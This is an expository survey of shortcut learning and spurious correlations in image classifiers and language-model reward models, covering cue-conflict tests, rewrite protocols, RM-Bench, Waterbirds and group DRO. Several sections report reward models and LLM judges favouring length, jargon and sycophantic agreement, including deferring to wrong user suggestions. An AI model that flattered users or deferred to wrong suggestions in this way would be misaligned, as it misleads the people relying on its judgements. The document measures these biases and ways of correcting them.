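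In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) put cues in 10% or 90% of the training data. They trained policies rather than reward models, using imitation of the chosen answers, DPO, and KTO, which learns from answers individually marked good or bad. The table shows how accuracy changed when the share of data with the cue rose from 10% to 90%, averaged over models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

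| Pattern in the chosen answers | Imitation | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contains a common word such as "number" | 55.1% to 56.7% | 77.5% to 78.1% | 80.2% to 80.7% |
| Maths: the result is between 1 and 5 | 53.8% to 64.3% | 78.7% to 77.9% | 80.0% to 75.1% |
| Questions on a document: contains a date | 39.9% to 42.3% | 31.1% to 30.2% | 30.4% to 31.7% |
| Questions on a document: always "no answer" | 46.5% to 10.8% | 30.9% to 28.4% | 30.7% to 20.0% |

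Stronger cues often did no visible harm, but accuracy is a poor test of some of them, because a policy can add the word "number" to every solution and still solve the problem. Accuracy fell most when the cue was the reply "no answer", because a policy that learns to give that reply can't also answer the question. DPO lost far less accuracy than imitation did.

In practice, the way developers collect pairs can create a strong cue by accident. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied a cheap procedure that uses two language models and always marks the larger one's answer as chosen. Suppose a formatting feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's answers and $p_r$ of the smaller one's. If the two models write independently, that feature alone identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

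$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, telling their answers apart by lists alone gives 75% accuracy. An overall average can also miss a cue that works within each subject. If the larger model uses lists 50 points more often for programming questions and 50 points less often for equally many maths questions, lists look useless across the whole dataset but give 75% accuracy on each subject.

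Curci and colleagues compared such data with a collection in which many models wrote the answers and a language model judged them. The chosen answer was longer 82% of the time with a Qwen pair and 87% with a Gemma pair, compared with 55% in the judged collection. Length barely distinguished chosen from rejected answers with an OLMo pair, but a simple classifier using 11 formatting features still separated that pair's answers to maths questions well, with an AUC of 0.83.

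During DPO training, policies ranked pairs from two generators correctly about 27% more often than judged pairs, but training on the two-generator pairs led to smaller benchmark gains. One small OLMo model improved by an average of 4.8 points with the judged data and lost 0.14 with the two-generator data. The judged data had both better labels and more varied sources, so Curci and colleagues also tried nine generators without a judge. This data gave larger average gains than the two-generator data for three of the four models they trained, though smaller gains than the judged data.

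In this case, training would favour the shortcut even without a preference for simple rules. The smaller model sometimes writes the better answer, but the label still marks the larger model's answer as the winner. The larger model's style therefore predicts the label better than quality does, and even the best-fitting model would use it.

### Starting from a language model

The networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments learned their features from scratch. A reward model starts from a language model that has been trained on a great deal of text and may already represent whether an answer is correct. Training then mostly selects among existing features, and a feature's prominence may matter more than how complicated it was to learn.

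Puli and colleagues' example suggests how this could help. Training favoured the cue there because its coordinate was ten times as large as the core one. If the core coordinate were just as large, a weight of 0.1 on it would be enough. The sum of squared weights would then be 0.01, less than the 0.04 for using the cue and memorising one exception. By this reasoning, training is less likely to favour length if the language model represents correctness as prominently as length. The maths results from Shuieh and colleagues fit this, since the starting models could already solve many of the problems and DPO remained accurate with a cue in 90% of the data. However, the models could have relied on the cue to some extent without it showing in their accuracy.

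Pretraining doesn't guarantee this protection. In the Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues used fixed features from a pretrained image network, and the larger models still failed on the rare groups. The reward models that favoured length in Verhoeven and colleagues' study also began as pretrained language models.

A model can even inherit a preference for a cue from the model it starts from. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on preference pairs that contained no bold type, yet it preferred the bold version in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, slightly more than chance would easily explain. It had started from a version of Llama 3 that was already tuned to follow instructions and used bold type heavily in its own answers.

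## Tests that set two cues against each other

Ordinary test data can't expose a shortcut, so researchers create inputs where core and spurious features disagree, or where only one of them changes.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues asked whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition, identify objects by shape or by surface texture. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. But the networks had not been trained on such pictures, so unfamiliarity might explain the gap.

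Style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, produced more natural-looking images. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

The full test covered 16 categories, including cats, clocks and bottles. Geirhos and colleagues chose 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures that all four networks they tested had classified correctly. For objects without a distinctive surface, the texture picture showed many of them together, such as bottles side by side. Pairing each shape category with each texture category five times gave 1,280 images. The researchers excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers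 told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

Let $n_s$ be the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. The share of shape decisions is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

which ignores answers that match neither. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people, whose instructions were to ignore the shape and report the texture, still showed a substantial bias towards shape.

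The networks' preference for texture came from their training pictures, not their design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures made 81% shape decisions. A ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs had the right label among its top five guesses for 92.9% of original photographs but only 16.4% of repainted ones. This drop fits the definition of a shortcut, although the repainted pictures were also harder to classify, since even the network trained on them reached only 79.0%.

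### What the shape share leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the ratio doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which labels the network can use. When CNNs could use all their labels, they identified 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures on average, which corresponds to a shape share of 16%. With a preselected set of classes, the averages were 20% and 30%, which corresponds to a shape share of 40%.

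Many of the images are also hard to read. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in a sample of them. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. The human figure of 95.9% may therefore be high partly because the shape was often the only cue people could name.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They note that style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and carried over colour and pieces of outline. People clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter. To disrupt shape,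 they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them, using nine squares for overall shape and 36 for local shape.

A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues suppressed texture, 83% when they disrupted overall shape, and 28% when they disrupted local shape. With local shape disrupted, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%. The researchers conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, but they didn't suppress each cue equally. By their own measures, the texture filter left about half of the texture, whereas shuffling 36 squares of the image left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the 80% may come from the remaining texture.

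*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) draws a distinction that fits both results. A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when the two disagree, but it doesn't measure how much the network depends on each cue in ordinary recognition. A network that classifies the cat with elephant skin by texture may still represent the cat's shape, and may use it on an ordinary photograph.

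### Changing one attribute of an answer

One conflict test for reward models pairs a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and the hard comparisons in RM-Bench are similar. The alternative is to change one attribute of an answer while trying to keep its content the same. This produces the two versions of a text that Veitch and colleagues' definition of counterfactual invariance requires.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, they used 100 questions and had a language model rewrite the answers to exaggerate that attribute. They tested four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, and three commercial language models acting as judges.

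Their examples show how hard it is to keep the content fixed. One short answer lists three benefits of exercise in ten words. The lengthened version has 41 words and adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. It also contains more jargon, such as "muscular fortification". In the example for vagueness, the rewrite drops specific claims about visceral fat and diabetes, which is almost unavoidable when making an answer vague.

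Texture is easier to separate from shape than length is from content. Style transfer mixes texture and shape to some extent, but an experimenter can also fill an object's exact silhouette with a texture such as elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues did this as a check and found a weaker texture bias in the networks than with style-transferred images. Length can't be isolated in the same way, because extra words either add content or dilute what is there.

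### Rewriting twice

A rewrite can also make unrequested changes. A language model that lengthens an answer may also correct its spelling and smooth its style, and a reward model may score the answer higher for those changes. To reduce this problem, Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a 2025 protocol from a group that includes Victor Veitch. A language model first rewrites the original answer $y$ into a version $y'$ with more of the attribute, then rewrites $y'$ into a version $y''$ without the excess. The test compares $y'$ with $y''$ instead of with $y$.

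A simple additive model shows why this helps. Suppose that greater length adds $\tau$ to the score and the rewriter's polish adds $u$. Then

$$r(x,y') - r(x,y) = \tau + u, \qquad r(x,y') - r(x,y'') = (\tau + u) - u = \tau.$$

If $\tau$ is 0.3 and $u$ is 0.4, comparing the long rewrite with the original gives 0.7, more than twice the effect of length. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.3.

Rewriting twice cancels the effect of the rewriter's polish only if both rewrites have the same amount of it. If the second rewrite added another 0.4 points, the estimate would be $-0.1$, which has the wrong sign. Rewriting twice also doesn't cancel the effect of content that changes with length. Suppose the long rewrite adds an example worth 0.5 points and the second rewrite removes it. The 0.5 then counts towards the effect of length in both comparisons.

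### What the models favoured

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two rates for each attribute. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people who compared the same two versions.

The models chose the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4%. They chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the lengthened version 60.1% of the time. The reward models' miscalibration exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon but was only about 15% for lists, which people also liked.

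To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They also correlated the difference in features between the two answers with the choices made on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was $-0.12$ for people and $+0.36$ for a strong reward model, so on average people slightly avoided the features that the model favoured. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices than of people's, which compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their opposite signs.

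The result for jargon suggests how this can happen. Jargon correlated with the chosen answer in the training pairs, but less strongly with human choices once the rewrites had isolated it. Perhaps expert answers tend to contain jargon, and people want the expertise without the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer another explanation, that people notice an attribute more when little else differs.

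Neither rate measures how strongly a model favours an attribute. The earlier linear reward model, with weights of 0.67 on correctness and 0.27 on length, ranked the correct answer higher in every pair. Between two equally correct answers, it would still always prefer the longer one, a skew of 100%.

Disagreement among people also inflates miscalibration. Suppose in every pair, 60% of people prefer the longer version. A reward model that predicted this perfectly would give the longer version the higher score every time, but a majority of three randomly chosen people would prefer it only 65% of the time. The perfect model would therefore have a miscalibration of 35%, close to the reported average. Averaging the predicted probabilities, instead of counting which version scored higher, would give the correct 60%.

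Rates above 50% are harder to explain this way, because a model that always picks the more popular version should disagree with the majority at most half the time. Ties may have contributed. If a participant declared a tie, the formula counts it as not preferring the exaggerated version, so a reward model that favours that version counts as wrong even though the participant had no preference.

### Correctness as the standard

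*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers instead of human votes. It tested five reward models, including the top model on RewardBench 2, partly to evaluate a remedy called mechanistic reward shaping.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171) and a lengthened correct one (477). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one has been lengthened. The oldest model, based on a network called DeBERTa, preferred the correct solution more often when it was lengthened, while several newer models preferred it less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues find that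 such efforts can create the opposite bias, which a test that looked only for a preference for length would have missed.

They also tested expressions of doubt. Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $U$ an opening phrase that expresses uncertainty. If a reward model is able to do the task, its scores should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I).$$

All five models preferred wrong answers without an expression of doubt to correct answers with one. Adding doubt to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

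Two further biases concern position and style. In multiple-choice questions, scores differed by 2% to 28% depending on the right option's place in the list. A reward model can have this bias even though it scores each answer separately, because the list is part of its input. Rewards also correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

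Fein and colleagues tested agreement with the user by adding the user's suggestion to the prompt. They included only questions for which the reward model had ranked the right answer highest when the prompt contained no suggestion.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
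| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The DeBERTa model agreed with right suggestions no more often than with wrong ones, so its rankings seem to have been fragile in general. The AllenAI model's behavior looks much more like deference.

This test comes closer to a clean swap of texture than any rewrite does, because only the prompt changes and the candidate answers stay word for word the same. Any change in the ranking must therefore come from the interaction between prompt and answer, the term $c(x,y)$ in the earlier split of the score. But the method works only for attributes that depend on the prompt. It can't test the effect of length, for example, because an answer's length is the same whatever the user suggests.

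### Searching for a reversal

The tests described so far start with an attribute that someone already suspects. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead searches for any rewording that reverses a ranking. Its main data are 2,312 pairs from HH-RLHF's harmlessness test set. A Skywork reward model with eight billion parameters ranked 61.9% of them correctly. For 41.0% of those correct rankings, the search found a paraphrase that reversed the order. Adding evaluative remarks to the ends of the answers reversed 36.0%.

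These rates measure how often the search succeeded, not how often an ordinary rewording would change the result. The inputs are therefore more like adversarial perturbations than a photo of a cow on a beach. The study defines instability by rewordings that leave people's preferences unchanged, but it does not report checking with people whether they do. A reader could reasonably take into account a remark that an answer is unreliable, since it is a claim about the answer.

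To find the cause inside the reward models, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish pairs whose rankings had flipped from the original pairs. On paraphrases, it did about as well as guessing (50.9% correct) when it used the eight-billion-parameter model's raw internal values, but it was right 94.6% of the time when it used the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes the reversals to "unstable features", which predict preferences but shift when the wording changes.

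The classifier may also have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style, because GPT-4o had rewritten all the flipped pairs and none of the original ones. When the researchers tested the same classifier on paraphrases by Claude, its accuracy fell to 72.5%. That is still well above chance, so the features carry some information that isn't specific to GPT-4o's paraphrases. Comparing the flipped pairs with paraphrases that left the ranking unchanged would separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of instability, just as RATE compares one rewrite with another.

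### People as the baseline

The texture experiment uses human judgment as the standard, and few people would dispute that a cat with strange skin is still a cat. With preference pairs, people may share the bias being tested. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured lists about as often as people did, so they showed no excess preference for lists by the human standard. A developer who considers the human preference a labeller bias would want to correct it in both the labels and the models.

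The choice of standard matters even more for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, the reward models slightly less often, and the commercial judges 75% to 85% of the time. Only the judges were too sycophantic compared with people, but all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested agreed with users too often when measured against correctness. The two studies also used different kinds of questions. Bharadwaj and colleagues used prompts that expressed opinions, such as a dismissive view of modern art, while Fein and colleagues used questions with right answers.

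The way researchers collect the human choices also affects the baseline. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked participants to compare two versions that differed mainly in one attribute and, for most attributes, to justify each choice in writing. The participants therefore probably thought about that attribute more than annotators usually do, and their choices may be closer to what people would endorse on reflection. If so, the reward model's choices may differ from theirs either because it exaggerated the original annotators' preference or because it accurately learned a bias those annotators had. Showing the same pairs to annotators under ordinary conditions would help distinguish these two causes.

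Correctness avoids this difficulty, but Fein and colleagues acknowledge that relying on it mostly limits their tests to verifiable tasks. Whether advice on exercise should come as a list has no verifiable answer, so a test of that preference must rely on somebody's judgement.

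## Groups and worst-group accuracy

Group evaluation sorts ordinary labelled examples by whether the spurious feature agrees with the label, then measures accuracy separately in each group. It takes less work than conflict tests and rewrites, which need specially made inputs.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. Each background shows either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set of 4,795 pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Label and background together define four groups.

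| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbird | about 185 | about 3,490 |

If $y$ is the label and $a$ the spurious feature, each group is a combination $g = (y,a)$. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier $f$ in whichever group it does worst:

$$\min_{g}\; \Pr\big[f(x) = y \mid g\big]$$

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average stays high despite this failure because the rare groups are small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures, so a network that got all of them wrong could still be right 98.8% of the time. To measure the rare groups reliably, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set. They calculated the average by weighting each group by its share of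 the training pictures.

### Training on the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a group counts in proportion to its size. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\ell$ the loss. Minimizing the worst group's loss also guards against any change in the groups' proportions, because the loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of their losses and so can't exceed the worst one.

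The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights always add up to 1. At every step it does the following:

1. It picks a group at random and draws a training example from it.
2. It multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ a step size, then rescales all the weights.
3. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to $q_g$.

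Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5, the step size is 0.5, and the losses are 2.0 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. After one draw from each, the first group's weight is about 0.71 and the second's is about 0.29. If the first group's loss then falls, its weight grows more slowly. Training requires group labels, but classifying new images does not.

The new objective often made no difference on its own. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on Waterbirds, on CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature) and on MultiNLI (with negation words as the spurious feature). The table shows test accuracy.

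| | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, full training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, full training | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
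| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, full training | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

After full training, the networks correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. The worst group's training loss was close to zero, so group DRO had almost nothing to reduce. The networks still failed on new examples from the rare groups.

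Regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly, changed this. Sagawa and colleagues either penalised large weights far more than usual (10,000 times more on Waterbirds) or stopped training early, after one pass through the pictures or three through MultiNLI. A network regularised this way has to make some mistakes on its training data. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training left those mistakes in the rare groups. Accuracy in the worst group was lower than without regularisation, and only 35.7% even on the training data. Group DRO with the same penalty raised that training accuracy to 97.5%, and most of the gain carried over to new pictures.

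The smallest group still had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This gives small groups more weight in training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

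A simpler method than group DRO draws examples from every group equally often. With the best settings for each method, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI its worst-group accuracy was only 64.8%, below that of ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

These settings were tuned on a validation set with group labels, which in Waterbirds was also balanced. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data. Improving accuracy on the rare groups can also lower it on others. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that on one version of an artificial dataset, group DRO raised accuracy on the rare groups from almost zero to about 50%, but reduced it on the common ones.

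### Aligned and conflicting pairs

Preference data can be grouped in the same way, using length as the cue and recording which of the two answers came first. The label is whether the first or second answer was chosen, and the cue is whether the first or second answer is longer.

| | First answer longer | Second answer longer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer chosen | aligned | conflicting |
| Second answer chosen | conflicting | aligned |

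Swapping the two answers changes both the row and the column, so it moves a pair to the diagonally opposite cell. A reward model that scores each answer separately ranks the pair the same way in either order, so the four groups reduce to two, aligned pairs and conflicting pairs, plus the pairs whose answers are equally long. A judge that reads both answers together can have a different accuracy in each of the four cells, so it is worth keeping them separate.

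Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of pairs, and a reward model ranks 90% of the aligned pairs and 39% of the conflicting ones correctly. Its average accuracy is

$$0.65 \times 0.90 + 0.35 \times 0.39 \approx 0.72,$$

and its worst-group accuracy is 39%. Another model that ranks 72% of the pairs correctly in both groups has the same average. If the longer answer won only 35% of the pairs in a new collection, and accuracy within each group stayed the same, the first model's average would fall to 57%, while the other's would remain at 72%.

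Conflicting pairs are also far more common than waterbirds on land, making up roughly 37% to 44% of the pairs in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied. An ordinary average already gives such a large group considerable weight, so group DRO has less to correct.

### Easy, normal and hard

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark with the easy and hard comparisons mentioned earlier, contains these groups by design. It has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote both answers for most prompts, so a reward model can't succeed simply by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. For the general questions, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers. People checked those results, and programs checked the code and mathematics.

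GPT-4o then wrote three versions of every answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer concise | normal | hard | hard |
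| Right answer detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Right answer detailed and formatted | easy | easy | normal |

The easy comparisons are aligned pairs, the hard ones are conflicting pairs, and the normal ones have equal style. All three levels use the same prompts and six answers, whereas in an ordinary dataset the conflicting pairs might be harder for reasons unrelated to length.

In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement", which makes it wrong. A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66.

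Ye and colleagues list the scores of twelve existing reward models, which range from 80.2% to 90.7% on easy comparisons and from 34.5% to 53.0% on hard ones. Nine of the twelve score below 50% on the hard comparisons, and so does the model trained with their own PRISM method. These are four of the twelve:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
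| URM-LLaMa-3-8B | 80.2% | 69.9% | 51.5% | 67.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |

Guessing would score about 50% at every level. A model that ranked answers only by style would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. A hard score below 50% therefore means that the model ranks the wrong answer first more than half the time when that answer has the more elaborate style. The Skywork model can recognise errors but gives too much weight to style. It ranks 74.7% of comparisons correctly when the styles match and 46.6% when the style favours the wrong answer, so in at least 28% of cases (74.7 minus 46.6) the difference in style changes its ranking from right to wrong.

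The top two models in the table are almost equally accurate when both answers have the same style, but differ by 17 points on hard comparisons, so they differ mainly in how much they rely on style. Part of the gap between easy and hard comparisons may have another cause, though. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, so a detailed answer may score higher partly because it has useful content that the summary left out.

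Recent papers such as *AdaJudge* (2026) and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still use the benchmark, and the gap has not closed for models with ordinary training. It is 50 points for the four-billion-parameter model from *DynaCF* (2026), about the same as for the models from 2024. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that earlier methods for reducing length bias consistently raised the hard score but lowered the easy one. A lower easy score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become worse at judging content, since it may only have lost the points it used to gain from style. The normal score helps to distinguish these two cases.

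### When the label is a human choice

The labels in RM-Bench and Waterbirds were either verified or never in doubt. Labels based on human choices, however, contain errors, many of which end up in the conflicting group.

In 1,000 pairs from the earlier collection in which annotators ignored length, the correct answer is the longer one 75% of the time. Annotators prefer the correct answer 70% of the time, whether it is longer or shorter.

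| | Annotator chose the correct answer | Annotator chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer longer | 525 (aligned) | 225 (conflicting) |
| Correct answer shorter | 175 (conflicting) | 75 (aligned) |

The labels are wrong for 75 of the 600 aligned pairs (12.5%) and 225 of the 400 conflicting pairs (56%). A perfect judge of correctness that ignored length would therefore agree with the labels on 87.5% of the aligned pairs and 44% of the conflicting ones, close to the 90% and 39% in the example above. When the labels are human choices, a score below 50% on conflicting pairs is therefore not enough to show that a reward model relies on length.

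*BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates reward models on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench and on Arena-StyleConflict, a new set built from human votes against the longer or more heavily formatted answer. Some of those voters probably noticed that the answer they rejected was worse, and others probably made a mistake. A low score on RM-Bench's hard comparisons is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than the same score on Arena-StyleConflict.

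Training on the worst group is riskier than testing on it. As shown earlier, a linear reward model trained in the ordinary way on such pairs gives length no weight. Its average loss is 0.83 on the conflicting group and 0.46 on the aligned group. Group DRO can bring both to 0.63, but only by changing the length weight to −0.42, so the model penalises length although the annotators were indifferent to it. It predicts that a correct answer wins 60% of the time when it is longer and 78% when it is shorter, when the true rate is 70% in both cases. Drawing aligned and conflicting pairs equally often has almost the same effect, with a length weight of −0.41.

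Regularisation can stop a large reward model from memorising individual errors, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the negative weight comes from the objective itself. The remedy is to group the pairs by whether the correct answer is the longer one, regardless of which answer the annotator chose. The perfect judge then agrees with the labels on 70% of pairs in both groups, so group DRO no longer favours penalising length. But this requires a trusted judgement of which answer is correct, which is unavailable for most preference pairs.

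### Cut-offs and combinations

A Waterbirds background is either water or land, but two answers can differ in length by one word or by 400. Grouping pairs by which answer is longer treats both differences the same. A developer can set a cut-off and count smaller differences as equal, but the reported worst-group accuracy then depends on the cut-off. Suppose the 39% on conflicting pairs came from 30% on pairs with large differences and 48% on an equal number with small ones. Counting the small differences as equal would lower the worst-group accuracy from 39% to 30% without any change in the model.

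RM-Bench uses fixed styles instead of an explicit cut-off, but its hard score still combines strong and weak versions of the cue. For general questions, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, almost nine times as many. For programming questions, the averages are 503 and 628, so the detailed answers are only a quarter longer.

Sorting pairs into groups also requires measuring each cue. A program can count words, but other cues need a judge, so Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate sycophancy from 0 to 10. Grouping pairs by such ratings would require another cut-off, and rating errors would put some pairs in the wrong group.

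The number of groups triples with each added cue, because each cue can be aligned, conflicting or equal in a pair. Two cues give nine groups and five give 243, and some of these groups can be very small. If each of five cues conflicted in 35% of pairs, independently of the others, only about 53 of 10,000 pairs would conflict on all five. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes the same objection to group-based methods for images, and adds that giving a few examples more weight doesn't make them cover the variety within a group.

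Group DRO can tolerate imprecise and superfluous groups, at least with a training set of 162,770 pictures and a substitute that closely tracks the true cue. Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA with 64 groups instead of four, replacing gender with whether the person wore lipstick and adding four attributes such as glasses and smiling. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

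### Groups of people

In work on preferences, "group" often has a different meaning: the people who made the choices. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, divide the data by the group each annotator belongs to, such as a demographic group or a company team. They apply the worst-group objective to the DPO loss, with an algorithm much like the one used on Waterbirds. On opinion data from around the world, they report better results for the worst-served groups and smaller differences between groups.

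Ramesh and colleagues use the same objective as Sagawa and colleagues, but for a different problem. In Waterbirds, the bird in a picture doesn't change with its background, so one rule can be right in all four groups. Two groups of people can want different answers to the same prompt, and then no single ranking satisfies both. Ramesh and colleagues therefore add the person's group to the prompt so the policy can answer each group differently, whereas Sagawa and colleagues don't give the network the group as an input.

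In the earlier example, 82% of annotators always choose lists and 18% always choose paragraphs. A reward model trained in the ordinary way has a loss of 0.20 for the majority and 1.71 for the minority. If the model's input doesn't identify the annotator's group, the loss for the worse-off group is lowest when the model scores lists and paragraphs equally, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69. The model then favors neither format, even though every annotator has a firm preference. If the input does identify the group, the model can bring both losses close to zero.

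Ordinary training neglects minorities in practice. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that during DPO training, the policy's implicit score difference grew for majority preferences but stayed negative and fell further for minority preferences. However, an annotator's loss can be high because of unusual tastes or careless clicking, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which. *BA-DPO* (2026) includes a baseline that applies group DRO to individual annotators and so gives more weight to the annotator with the highest loss, which suits someone with unusual tastes. Another baseline, adapted from Crowd-PrefRL, gives that annotator less weight, which suits someone who clicks carelessly.

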